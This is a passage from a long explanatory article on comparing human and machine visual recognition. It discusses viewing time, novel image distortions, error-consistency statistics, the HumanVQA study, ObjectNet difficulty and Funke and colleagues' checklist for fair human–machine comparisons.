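This design is reasonable for scientists who want to know whether networks resemble the early stages of human vision, but it puts people at a disadvantage if the question is who can recognise more distorted photographs. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time, and other researchers have since measured the effect of longer viewing. The word "feedforward" is an interpretation, because a mask reduces feedback in the brain but may not prevent it. The experiments directly support the claim that the best networks of 2021 outscored a few people who saw each image for a fifth of a second.

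### How new were the 2025 distortions?

The 2021 results left open whether the networks had learned to cope with unfamiliar images or had simply met the distortions in training. A network trained on hundreds of millions of web images has seen plenty of blurred, grey and badly compressed photographs. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a large public collection of web images, and easily found examples like those in ImageNet-C, a widely used test with blur, noise and simulated weather. They therefore designed six more artificial distortions, each at five levels of strength:

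- Mosaic rebuilds the photograph from small tiles, each taken from another photograph of matching colour.
- Vertical lines redraws it as short coloured strokes.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image and its colours sideways.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers it with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers scatters small patches of other photographs over it.

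The researchers offer three kinds of evidence that the new images are less familiar to web-trained models than those in ImageNet-C. The first is the search through LAION. They also used features computed by a network to measure each collection's distance from LAION, which was about 70 for the new images and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Finally, models scored much lower on the new images.

Low scores are weak evidence of novelty, because a distortion can be hard without being new. People averaged only 47% on these images. The numerical distance is more informative, but it compares whole collections, so it can't rule out that a collection of billions contains some similar pictures. It very likely does, because photo mosaics and glitch art are established genres.

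A further experiment tested whether the distorted images still contained enough information to classify. One model received extra training on photographs with the same six distortions, and its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. This gain is better evidence that the model had not already seen many such images, because the extra training should have helped less if it had. The model then outscored the best person on all six distortions, which repeats the lesson of 2018 about models that prepare for the exact test.

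The claim that the distortions were new to the models is weakest for the two that cover up the object, stickers and geometric shapes. The two most accurate models, both from the EVA family, were trained by filling in hidden parts of images. Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain why such models do so well on these two distortions. Overall, the exact distortions were probably new to the models, though the models had already learned some of the skills required.

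### The best model against the best person

Twenty students took part, and the researchers excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. The other 19 each saw 600 distorted images. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and participants then had two seconds to choose one of 16 categories. The categories differed somewhat from those used in 2018. The warm-up used other distortions, so participants had no practice with the six test distortions.

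Participants viewed the images for more than twelve times as long as in 2021, so a lead for the models is stronger evidence here. They also received a $0.50 bonus for each block of 60 images in which they passed a threshold, which the paper gives as 90% accuracy. If that means 90% of answers correct, the bonus can't have been much of an incentive, because even the best person averaged 78.7% on the easiest distortion.

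The table gives the accuracy of people, of the best model on each distortion, and of the single model EVA-02.

| | Average person | Best person | Best model | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 76.4% |
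| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 70.5% | 66.8% |

Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" score of 55.2% in the bottom row combines different people's top scores on each distortion. Only about six people saw any one distortion, so each top score is the best of about six people, not of all 19.

Each person classified about 300 images per distortion, so luck alone would put the top scorer of six equally good people three to four points above the average. The actual top scorers were 6 to 12 points above it, so these students did differ in ability, which suggests that a larger group would contain someone better. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of sixty people would beat the best of six by roughly 5 to 10 points. People would then be ahead on mosaic, vertical lines and glitched images, but still far behind on the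 checkerboard and the geometric shapes, and well behind the best model on stickers.

Luck hardly affects the models' scores, because most models classified almost 22,000 images per distortion. But the best-model column combines three models picked after the results were known, and nobody could choose the right one without knowing in advance which distortion to expect. EVA-02 alone is a fairer comparison. It beats the best person on four of the six distortions, so the main finding doesn't depend on combining models.

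The result depends on choosing a strong model. Li and colleagues tested 58 models and published scores by distortion for 18 of them. Only four of the 18 had a higher overall average than the composite best person, and nine beat the average person. Two general models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o (54.1%) and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%), scored between the average person and the composite best person.

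The models may also have won partly by using the background. At the strongest level, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and the researchers think that some models picked up clues from around it, such as water around a boat. This is a legitimate way to choose the right category, so the higher score counts for that task, but it overstates how well the models recognise objects.

### Whether people and models miss the same images

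A model can be more accurate than people and still fail on images that people find easy. If a model gets 95% of a set of images right, a person gets 75% right, and their errors are independent, then the person will be right and the model wrong on 3.75% of the set. Replacing the person with the model would raise overall accuracy but introduce mistakes on those images.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency to measure how far two observers fail on the same images. The calculation starts with the observed agreement, c_obs, which is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. Two accurate observers will agree often by chance, so the next step is to calculate how much agreement to expect if their errors are independent. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, this is

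c_exp = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that would be possible:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If two observers are each right on 95% of images and their errors are independent, they are expected to both be right on 90.25% and both be wrong on 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5% by chance. If they classify 1,000 images, each makes 50 errors, and κ depends on how many of these errors fall on the same images.

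| Shared errors | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | −0.05 |
| 2.5, as expected by chance | 90.5% | 0 |
| 20 | 94.0% | 0.37 |
| 50 | 100% | 1 |

Even at 94% agreement, each observer here makes 30 errors that the other avoids. A κ near zero is good evidence that two observers work in different ways, but a high κ doesn't prove that they work in the same way, because different methods can fail on the same hard images.

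In the 2020 experiments, people were fairly consistent with one another on outlines, silhouettes and images with conflicting shape and texture. Networks were even more consistent with one another. Consistency between people and networks was close to zero on two of the three image sets.

More accurate networks did not necessarily become more like people. The figures below, from Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 study, are averages over the 17 sets.

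| Network | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 82.9% | 0.17 |
| Vision transformer, 14 million images | 73.3% | 0.21 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 70.8% | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.9% | 0.21 |
| AlexNet | 43.4% | 0.17 |

Noisy Student was almost twice as accurate as AlexNet, but its errors were no more similar to people's. CLIP matched people most closely, though people still agreed more with one another than with CLIP.

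Part of this pattern comes from the measure. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that κ can't be high when two observers differ much in accuracy. In the earlier example, if the model with 95% accuracy fails only on images that the person with 75% also misses, their errors overlap as much as possible, but κ is only 0.27. A model that overtakes people will therefore tend to look less human even if nothing else about it changes. The same limit may help explain why, in the 2021 data, more accurate networks were more consistent with people on the five sets where people led, since gains in accuracy there narrowed the difference.

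Klein and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the 2021 results by repeatedly resampling the trials. The gap between people and networks remained, but most differences between similarly ranked networks could have been due to chance. With 400 trials, the interval for a single κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and images hard enough to keep accuracy around 75%, because above 90% there are too few errors to compare.

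On the 2025 distortions, consistency (κ) between people and models ranged from about 0 to 0.45, and Li and colleagues concluded that the models use different strategies from people. That may be right, but these data are weak evidence for it. Each image had only one human answer, so we can't measure how consistent people were with one another, and a κ of 0.4 might be close to the human level. Unequal accuracy also limited κ. On the geometric shapes, the best model scored 81% and the average person 34%, so κ over the whole set couldn't have exceeded about 0.22.

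### Distortions graded by human difficulty

An average score across many distortions depends on how strong each one is, and researchers have usually set the strength in units that don't measure how hard the images are for people. No formula converts degrees of rotation into an equally harmful amount of blur. Xu, Dickens and colleagues used the human scores from 2021 to put the distortions on a common scale in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026).

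They first converted each accuracy p into its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. For each distortion at each strength, they then calculated

Δ = (average log-odds on distorted images − average on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images

A Δ of −3 means the distortion lowered human performance by three times the normal spread between people's scores on undistorted images. The distorted images fell into four groups, from those that people find about as easy as normal images to those on which they can only guess. Xu, Dickens and colleagues leave the last group out of comparisons with models, because errors on unrecognisable images can't be used to learn how anyone sees.

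The grading shows that an overall average can hide changes in who is ahead. Models were typically more accurate than people on the easiest group, but people often outperformed the models when strong blur made images much harder. A test's average would therefore favour the models if most of its distortions were mild, and people if it included plenty of heavy blur.

Difficulty also changed which models erred most like people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues combined error consistency with a second measure, how often two observers give the same wrong answer, and divided the result by the level found between people. Models trained on images paired with text scored well at both moderate and high difficulty. Convolutional networks, an older type that includes ResNet-50, were closer to people than vision transformers were on moderately hard images, but further from them on very hard ones. No model reached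 the level of agreement between people.

The scale relies on the original experiments, in which only four people saw each distortion at each strength, so a distortion near the border between two groups could easily end up in the other group if four different people took the test. Matching images by how hard people find them doesn't make models and people equally accurate on them, so the cap on κ still affects some of the rankings.

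## How viewing time and question order change human scores

The experiments on distorted images gave people between a fifth of a second and 2.5 seconds to look, but they also used different images and models, so they can't show how much viewing time matters by itself. *HumanVQA*, a November 2026 study from the California Institute of Technology, had participants answer the same questions about the same pictures under four viewing conditions. Their average accuracy ranged from 66.9% to 81.0%. The study also tested 20 AI models on the questions, and 13 beat people in the hardest viewing condition, but only 6 beat people in the easiest.

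### The same questions under four conditions

The researchers drew 960 questions at random, 96 from each of ten benchmarks for vision-language models, which take a picture and a text together. Some questions, for example, ask for the colour of an object, and others ask which of two captions fits the picture. The researchers cut every question to two options, one right and one wrong, so that a guess had a 50% chance of being correct on every benchmark.

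They then showed each picture either for 80 milliseconds or until the participant moved on, and showed the question either only after the picture or both before and after it. A mask followed every picture, and participants could take as long as they liked to answer. One hundred people took part online, each answering 240 questions. Another 20 took the same test in a laboratory, and 33 more answered a version with the original number of options. The 153 participants completed 35,136 trials in total. The accuracies in the table come from the 100 online participants.

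| Condition | Viewing time | Question shown before the picture? | Human accuracy | Models that scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | No | 66.9% | 13 of 20 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Yes | 68.7% | 13 of 20 |
| Free viewing | Self-paced | No | 75.8% | 7 of 20 |
| Guided search | Self-paced | Yes | 81.0% | 6 of 20 |

Extra viewing time raised accuracy by about 9 points when people saw the question only afterwards, and by about 12 when they already knew it. Knowing the question first added 5.2 points for people who could look as long as they liked. It added only 1.8 points for people who got just a glimpse, a gain barely distinguishable from chance. Extra time and knowing the question first together raised accuracy by 14 points (95% interval 12.5 to 15.6), with gains on individual benchmarks ranging from 6.7 to 24.4 points.

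These percentages understate the effect, because half of all guesses are right. Suppose people either know an answer or guess at random. If g is the success rate of guessing and p is their accuracy, the share of answers they know is

k = (p − g) / (1 − g)

On that assumption, people knew 34% of the answers after a glimpse and 62% under guided search.

Whether the mid-scoring models beat people depended on the condition under which people were tested. Seven models, with scores between 68.9% and 75.9%, beat people who had only a glimpse but not people who used guided search. The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 93.5% and beat people under every condition.

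Even guided search compares the models with an average individual, but a panel's accuracy can be estimated from the published counts. Between four and nine people answered each question under guided search. Their majority vote was right on 28 questions that Gemini-3.8-Flash missed, and the model was right on between 32 and 71 that the vote missed. The vote's accuracy was therefore 0.4 to 4.5 points below the model's, or roughly 90%. The researchers counted tied votes as correct, which raises the panel's accuracy by about two points. Of the six models that beat the average person, two scored below 84% and would do worse than this panel. Another three scored 87–88% and would at best match it.

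### What people see before their eyes can move

People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so they inspect a picture by moving their eyes around it. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* reports that people looking at a scene pause on each spot for about 300 milliseconds on average. A picture shown for 80 milliseconds disappears before the eyes can move, and so does nearly any picture shown for 200 milliseconds, a common duration in laboratory tests.

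People can get the gist of a scene, such as whether it is indoors or outdoors, from their first glance. Fei-Fei, Iyer and colleagues (2007), in *What do we perceive in a glance of a real-world scene?*, showed 22 people 90 photographs for between 27 and 500 milliseconds and asked them to write down whatever they had seen. People reported shading and shapes after the shortest views, and began to identify things only when the views were longer. But they don't seem to work out the layout of a place before they recognise what kind of place it is. Anderson, Elder and colleagues (2022), in *The time-course of real-world scene perception*, tested this with views of 13 to 107 milliseconds and found that neither judgement came first.

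A glimpse is therefore often enough to tell a beach from a road, but not to identify the colour of a small bag at the edge of a crowd. People have to move their eyes to see that, and they know where to look if they know the question. Webcam recordings of the 20 laboratory participants in *HumanVQA* are consistent with this. People who had read the question first looked mostly at the relevant parts of the picture, while the others spread their gaze widely. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because webcams track gaze only roughly.

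Knowing the target matters less when people have only a glimpse. The psychologist Mary Potter showed people rapid sequences of pictures and asked them to spot one she had described beforehand. They beat chance even at 113 milliseconds per picture. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* reports that in a later experiment, people still beat chance at under 80 milliseconds, even though they learned what the target was only after the sequence had ended. People evidently take in some of a picture before they know what they will be asked about it, which may be why asking the question in advance helped so little when they had only a glimpse.

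### Trading speed for accuracy

Extra viewing time improves people's accuracy most when viewing times are short. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) reports an online experiment in which people identified objects after seeing them for between 25 milliseconds and two seconds. At 100 milliseconds, their accuracy had already reached 92% of its two-second level. On questions that require a search, accuracy keeps improving over longer viewing times.

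When people set their own pace, they usually stop after a few seconds. The median self-paced view in *HumanVQA* lasted between 1.8 and 2.7 seconds, depending on the condition. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), 24 people could look at each object for as long as they wanted, and took 2.0 seconds on average. "Unlimited" viewing in such studies means that participants had no time limit, so the scores don't show how well they could have done if they had spent a minute on each picture.

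A time limit can also apply to the answer instead of the picture. In *SATBench* (2022), people had to classify images when a beep sounded, 500 to 1,500 milliseconds into the trial, and then learned whether they had answered too early or too late. Testing at several deadlines produces a curve of accuracy against time, similar to the tradeoff curve Karpathy used to describe human accuracy. The glimpse conditions in *HumanVQA* limited only how long people saw the picture, so a deadline on answers would probably have lowered the scores further.

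### Minimum viewing time on ImageNet and ObjectNet

Viewing time can also measure how hard a picture is. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) defined an image's minimum viewing time as the shortest display that lets most people name the object in it. They measured it for images from ImageNet and from ObjectNet, which some of the same researchers built in 2019.

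ObjectNet consists of new photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes. Its makers controlled the camera's viewpoint, so a model can't rely on seeing objects at the angles typical of web photographs. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) recounts that models trained on ImageNet scored about 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet. Clutter caused part of that drop. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) found that cropping the photographs to the object recovered 20 to 30 points, and that a few objects were very hard for people too.

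Mayo and colleagues took photographs of 50 kinds of object from both sets and cropped them closely. Online workers saw each image for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds, followed by a mask. They then chose the object's name from a list of 50, with no time limit. Seven people saw each image at each duration, which gave 200,382 usable judgements on 4,771 images. With only seven people, one different answer can move an image into a neighbouring difficulty group, but averages over hundreds of images are more reliable.

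The two image sets were about equally hard for people, but ObjectNet was much harder for models. The table gives model accuracy on the easiest images, which most people recognised after seeing them for 17 milliseconds, and on the hardest, for which 250 milliseconds wasn't enough.

| Model | ImageNet, easiest | ImageNet, hardest | ObjectNet, easiest | ObjectNet, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.4% | 64.7% | 80.3% | 27.0% |
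| Noisy Student | 95.0% | 65.5% | 76.9% | 20.9% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 98.1% | 72.3% | 97.4% | 70.1% |

In 2021, the Noisy Student network outscored people on distorted images when people had 200 milliseconds to look, but it recognised only about 20% of the hardest ObjectNet images.

On these hardest images, whether CLIP outperforms people depends on how long people can look. By definition, fewer than half of the people recognised each image at 250 milliseconds, so CLIP beats people who look that briefly. People tested in the laboratory with 10 seconds to look recognised nearly all of the images, far more than CLIP did. Choosing images that people fail on at a glance makes brief viewers look worse than they would on a random sample, but it can't explain why extra time made these images easy for people when they remained hard for the models.

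Mayo and colleagues estimate that nearly 90% of a model's score on either set comes from images that are easy for people. With so few hard images in a benchmark, human scores have little room to improve with longer viewing, and models may look closer to human level than they are.

The laboratory test, with 12 people and 200 of the images, also showed that online testing set the human score too low for long viewing and too high for very short viewing. At 10 seconds, the laboratory participants scored about ten points higher than the online workers, probably because they were less distracted. At 17 milliseconds, they scored only half as much as the online workers, because many home monitors keep an image visible for longer than intended. This timing error had less effect on the much longer 80-millisecond displays in *HumanVQA*, which had a median logged duration of 83.9 milliseconds.

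### Published scores that a new test did not reproduce

*HumanVQA* audited the 101 reports behind the benchmarks in VLMEvalKit, a toolkit for testing vision-language models, and found that almost none described viewing conditions. A language model located the relevant passages, and a researcher checked every entry. Of the 49 reports with a human baseline, 28 didn't give the number of people tested, and only one, for a benchmark on long documents, gave a time limit. The researchers point out that the tests may have been careful even though the reports leave out these details.

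Three of the ten benchmarks in the experiment had a single published human score to compare with the new ones.

| Benchmark | Published human score | Glimpse | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 89.5% | 66.5% | 87.5% |
| MMVP | 95.7% | 65.1% | 82.5% |
| V* | 98.95% | 48.0% | 60.6% |

The published scores cover each benchmark's full set of questions in the original format, so small gaps mean little. On Winoground, guided search comes within two points of the published score. The 13-point gap on MMVP is probably an underestimate, because the published score counts a pair of questions as correct only if both answers are correct. If people's errors were independent, 82.5% accuracy on single questions would give only about 68% on pairs.

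V* has the largest gap, at 38 points. For V* (2023), Wu and Xie wrote 191 questions about small details in large, crowded photographs averaging 2,246 by 1,582 pixels. The published human score amounts to two mistakes in 191 questions. In the new test, people did no better than guessing after a glimpse, and only a little better than guessing under free viewing.

Small screens are the most likely reason. The median browser window in the online test was 1,536 pixels wide, and the largest pictures filled at most 62.5% of that, or 960 pixels. An average V* photograph therefore shrank to about half its width or less, and participants couldn't zoom in. If shrinking erased the detail a question asked about, extra viewing time couldn't help. Enlarging the pictures from 2.5 to 6.7 inches across raised accuracy over all ten benchmarks by only 2.7 points, which seems to count against this explanation.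 The researchers respond that some targets may have been too small at every size they tried.

The models' results support the screen explanation. Many of the models processed the photographs at higher resolution than people saw them. About 76% of the questions that the eleven strongest models tended to answer correctly and the human majority missed came from V* and two other benchmarks of detailed real-world scenes, which supplied only 30% of all questions. On such questions, the guided-search score partly depends on the display.

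The choice of human score would have changed the verdict on Wu and Xie's system, SEAL, which searches a photograph by cropping into smaller and smaller parts of it. SEAL scored 75.4%, far below the published human score but well above the 60.6% scored by people who couldn't zoom. Neither human score is a good basis for calling SEAL subhuman or superhuman, because the people in the remeasurement couldn't take the close-up views that SEAL could, and the published score has no stated viewing conditions for other researchers to repeat.

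### Two options or four

The 33 additional participants answered 192 of the questions with their original options, which averaged four per question. They were 16 to 21 points less accurate than people who had seen the same questions with two options. Most of this drop comes from guessing, which succeeds half the time with two options and about a quarter of the time with four. The last two columns of the table show the share of answers people knew, estimated with the earlier formula.

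| Condition | Accuracy, two options | Accuracy, original options | Known, two options | Known, original options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 59.2% | 41.1% | 18% | 21% |
| Cued glimpse | 62.3% | 41.5% | 25% | 22% |
| Free viewing | 67.2% | 51.0% | 34% | 35% |
| Guided search | 73.6% | 57.8% | 47% | 44% |

Once scores are corrected for guessing, the two-option and four-option formats give nearly the same results, and in both, people still score far higher with guided search than with a glimpse. Comparing a model's four-option score with a two-option human score would make the model look much worse than it is.

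The choice of format can change the result even when humans and models use the same one. Qwen2.5-3B led guided-search participants by 8 points with two options but trailed them by 6.5 with the original options. Over these 192 questions, eight models beat guided-search participants in the two-option format and six did in the original format. Some models can apparently reject one random wrong answer but not all the wrong answers in the original format.

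### Brief viewing as a way to study mechanism

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) gives a further reason for brief viewing when the question is how people and networks process images. Adversarial examples are images with small changes calculated to make a network give a wrong answer, and researchers had assumed that people were immune to them. The experiment used pictures altered so that ten networks would mistake a cat for a dog, for example, or a spider for a snake. Then 38 people saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of masks, and chose between the two animals or, in some sessions, two vegetables.

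Most people made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals, including 29 of 35 people in the sessions with cats and dogs. Any added pattern might make a picture harder to see, so the researchers also tested the same pattern turned upside down, and 22 of the 35 did worse with the pattern the right way up. In another control, neither answer was correct. People might have to call an altered picture of an aeroplane a cat or a dog, for instance. They chose the animal the alteration was meant to suggest more often than chance would predict.

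With unlimited time, people would have identified nearly every picture correctly, so the experiment couldn't have shown an effect. Elsayed and colleagues also wanted to limit feedback within the brain, as Geirhos and colleagues did in their tests with distorted images. Elsayed and colleagues report that the alterations generally don't fool people who can look for as long as they like, though they checked this less carefully, mostly by inspecting the pictures themselves. The experiment is good evidence that early human vision shares some weaknesses with these networks, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that a network recognises cats as well as people do.

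*HumanVQA* similarly uses its four conditions to test which group of people each model's mistakes resemble most. Six of the 20 models are dual encoders, which summarise the picture before they receive the question. The other 14 process the picture and question together. Five of the six dual encoders made mistakes most like those of people who had only glimpsed the picture, while 11 of the other 14 models made mistakes most like those of people who had set their own pace.

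The dual encoders were also the least accurate models, and their low accuracy alone would make their errors resemble those of people who saw the image only briefly. For the strongest of the other models, the resemblance to self-paced viewers is greater than accuracy predicts but still modest, with a κ of about 0.4 at best, compared with 0.63 between one guided-search participant and the majority of the rest.

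Asking models to imitate people under each condition didn't work as a substitute for testing people. The researchers told 12 models to predict a person's answer in each condition, such as after a glimpse or after looking freely. The accuracy of a model's predictions varied by at most three points between conditions, while people's accuracy varied by 14.

### Which condition is fair?

The researchers recommend guided search as the standard human baseline for vision-language models. Most such models receive the question together with the picture, with no 80-millisecond limit on viewing. Guided search also gave the most consistent human answers, with everyone agreeing on 45% of the questions, compared with 22% after a glimpse. It is the fairest of the four conditions for testing a claim that a model answers questions about pictures better than people do.

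The researchers also say that guided search scores are not the upper limit of human performance. For benchmarks that depend on small details, they recommend letting people zoom in or see the picture at full resolution, or labelling the human score as limited by the display. Stronger incentives might also raise scores, since participants could move on whenever they liked and usually did within three seconds.

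Showing people the question only after the picture mimics how a dual encoder works, but it makes their scores depend on memory as well as sight. People have to remember the picture until the question arrives, whereas a dual encoder keeps its summary of the picture intact. Such a test can help to explain a model's mistakes, but it handicaps people when the aim is to compare accuracy.

Human scores after a glimpse are the right baseline when the job allows only a glimpse, as when a driver checks a mirror. If a model outscores people who see a road scene for 80 milliseconds, that result is relevant to a warning system that must react just as fast, but it is little help in deciding whether the model should replace someone who can study the same picture at a desk.

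## Matching the test conditions for people and machines

The practice each side gets, the form of the question, the answer options and the choice of test items can matter as much as viewing time in deciding whether a machine outscores people. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that scored 99.95% at telling closed shapes from open ones, while people scored 88.4%. When the lines changed from black to white, the network fell almost to chance, while people did about as well as before.

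Funke and colleagues offer a checklist of five points for anyone who compares people with machines:

- Isolate the property in question, because people and networks differ in many ways at once.
- Give both sides equivalent conditions, and state any differences that remain.
- Distinguish a mechanism that is enough to solve a task from one that the task requires.
- Test whether a finding holds for other images and tasks.
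- Resist human bias, such as the assumption that a machine that succeeds must work as people do.

The checklist is for researchers who study how people and networks see, but its points about test conditions and about other images apply equally to a claim that a machine is superhuman.

### Closed shapes in black and white

Each drawing contained an outline of three to nine straight lines, surrounded by 10 to 25 distracting lines. The outline was closed in half of the drawings and had a gap in the other half. Funke and colleagues further trained ResNet-50, which had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, on 14,000 of these drawings. It then classified 99.95% of new ones correctly.

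Nineteen people took a different test. On each trial they saw two drawings, one closed and one open, for a tenth of a second each. They then had 1.2 seconds to say whether the closed one came first or second.

This format made the task easier for people, because they only had to decide which of two drawings looked more closed, while the network had to judge each drawing by itself. Under the bell-curve model of signal detection theory, the same sensitivity d′ gives different accuracies in the two formats:

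- two drawings, one of each kind: z(accuracy) = d′ / √2
- one drawing, with no leaning towards either answer: z(accuracy) = d′ / 2

An accuracy of 88.4% on pairs implies a d′ of about 1.69, which corresponds to about 80% on single drawings. If the test formats had matched, the network's lead would therefore have been about 20 points instead of 12.

The short viewing time put people at a disadvantage, though, because anyone with time to trace the outline would probably make few mistakes. The scores support the claim that the network beats people who only glimpse each drawing.

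Funke and colleagues also tested the network, without further training, on 15 variants of the drawings. The table shows some of them.

| Drawings | People | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Black lines, as in training | 88.4% | 99.95% |
| White lines | 90.5% | Close to 50% |
| Lines of a different width | No score | Close to 50% |
| Dashed, curved outlines | No score | Close to 50% |
| Small curved outlines | No score | High |
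| Outlines with more corners | No score | High |

The researchers picked the best cut-off between "open" and "closed" for each variant, so a badly placed cut-off can't explain the network's failures. On white lines, people scored about 40 points higher than the network. They had first practised on 48 trials with white lines, and the network had no such practice, but so few trials probably explain only a small part of the gap.

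Only one of the 15 variants, white lines, has a human score. Funke and colleagues assume that people would do well on the rest. This is very likely for thicker lines, but less certain for dashed outlines that people see for a tenth of a second. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses anthropofabulation, the bias of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Assuming a human score instead of measuring it can introduce this bias.

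The network's high score on the original drawings doesn't show that it had learned what a closed shape is. Vision scientists believe that people link the pieces of an outline across the whole picture. To find out whether the task requires such linking, Funke and colleagues trained a second network, BagNet-33, which processes a drawing of 256 by 256 pixels only as separate patches of 33 by 33. It can't follow a line around a shape, yet it was right on almost 90% of the drawings.

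BagNet-33 had relied on an accidental clue. The distracting lines were all at least 32 pixels long, so a shorter line with a loose end usually belonged to an open outline. When the researchers included short distracting lines, BagNet-33 failed. ResNet-50 still did well, so it must have relied mainly on something else, which the experiments did not identify.

### Crops chosen for people and crops chosen for a machine

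Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest piece of a picture that people can still recognise. They made ever smaller or coarser crops of ten greyscale pictures, each of a different kind of object. About 14,000 people online judged 3,553 crops between them. Each person saw only one crop from each picture, with no time limit.

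A crop counted as minimal if at least half of the people recognised it, but fewer than half recognised any of its five slightly smaller or coarser versions. The fall in recognition from a minimal crop to these versions is called the recognition gap. It was 71 percentage points for people and 14 for the computer programs of the time. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes critical for recognition that the programs lacked.

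However, their choice of crops guaranteed a gap in human recognition. A minimal crop is by definition at the edge of what people can recognise, so reducing it further must lower the number of people who recognise it. A program may reach its limit at a different crop. According to Funke and colleagues, the 71-point figure also comes from a stricter selection of minimal crops that more than 65% of people recognised and reduced versions that fewer than 20% did. This selection guarantees a human gap of at least 45 points.

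Funke and colleagues repeated the search with BagNet-33 in place of people. They cropped or coarsened each picture step by step, always keeping the version that gave the network the most confidence in the right answer. They stopped when its confidence fell below 50% for every smaller or coarser version. At that last step, its confidence fell by 99 points on average.

They also describe a 2019 study by Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix, who used another automatic procedure to find crops at the edge of a network's ability. The network had a fairly large gap on those crops and people had a small one, the reverse of the 2016 result.

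The 99 points don't mean that the machine's gap is larger than the human one, because they measure one network's confidence, which tends to jump between extremes, while the human figure measures how many people were right. They also come from only three of the original ten pictures, because one matched no ImageNet category and the network did not reach 50% confidence on six others even when shown the whole picture. In a set of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, about 60% produced a minimal crop, and the gap was again large.

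The machine figures of 14 and 99 points also come from different programs, so the change of crops may not explain the whole difference. Still, the experiment shows that a sharp drop isn't unique to people. Two parts of the original finding remain. People and programs stop recognising an object at different crops, and people recognised the human-chosen minimal crops better than the programs of 2016 did.

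### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) treats the recognition gap as a case of a more general problem. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does when tested. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim".

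Psychologists use the distinction to compare minds that can't take the same test. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, rather than because they don't know that things fall. When they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating object to fall.

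In comparisons with machines, the eye or the screen can limit how well people do. A slight adversarial change to an image can make a network switch its answer from "panda" to "gibbon" while people notice nothing. Some of these changes are in the digital file the network receives but are too small to alter any pixel value on an ordinary monitor, so people looking at the monitor cannot see them. This weakens the argument, made by some researchers, that such cases are evidence that people and networks process images in very different ways.

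A fixed list of answers can put a machine at a disadvantage. For example, a network trained on ImageNet can only label a meaningless pattern of black, white and grey bars "crossword puzzle", whereas a person can say that it looks a bit like a crossword puzzle but isn't one.

Firestone suggests three remedies. Researchers can give the machine human limits, for example by passing its images through a model of the human retina, as Elsayed and colleagues did. They can restrict people to the machine's options, for example by making them choose from its list of categories. Or they can give each side its own version of the task, as Funke and colleagues did with the image crops.

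Firestone is mainly interested in whether people and machines see alike. A claim that a machine is superhuman is about performance, so a human limit should count only if it also applies on the job. Baggage inspectors have to use their eyes, so a machine's ability to detect what eyes can't should count. Fatigue should count too if the work lasts all day. As *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring. But the baseline will be too low if the test monitor loses detail or the experiment tires people more than the job would.

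Firestone also describes one difference between people and machines that seemed to remain under a fair test. Kim, Ricci and Serre had trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network still hadn't learned the task after a million. Funke and colleagues then trained ResNet-50, which has far more layers, on 28,000 examples of each of the 23 problems in the same collection. It scored above 90% on all of them, so the earlier failure came from those networks and their training.

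When trained on only 1,000 examples, ResNet-50 still did worse on same-or-different problems than on problems about spatial arrangement. Funke and colleagues respond that people bring a lifetime of visual experience to the task, so comparing how many examples people and machines need isn't fair either.

### The answers on offer

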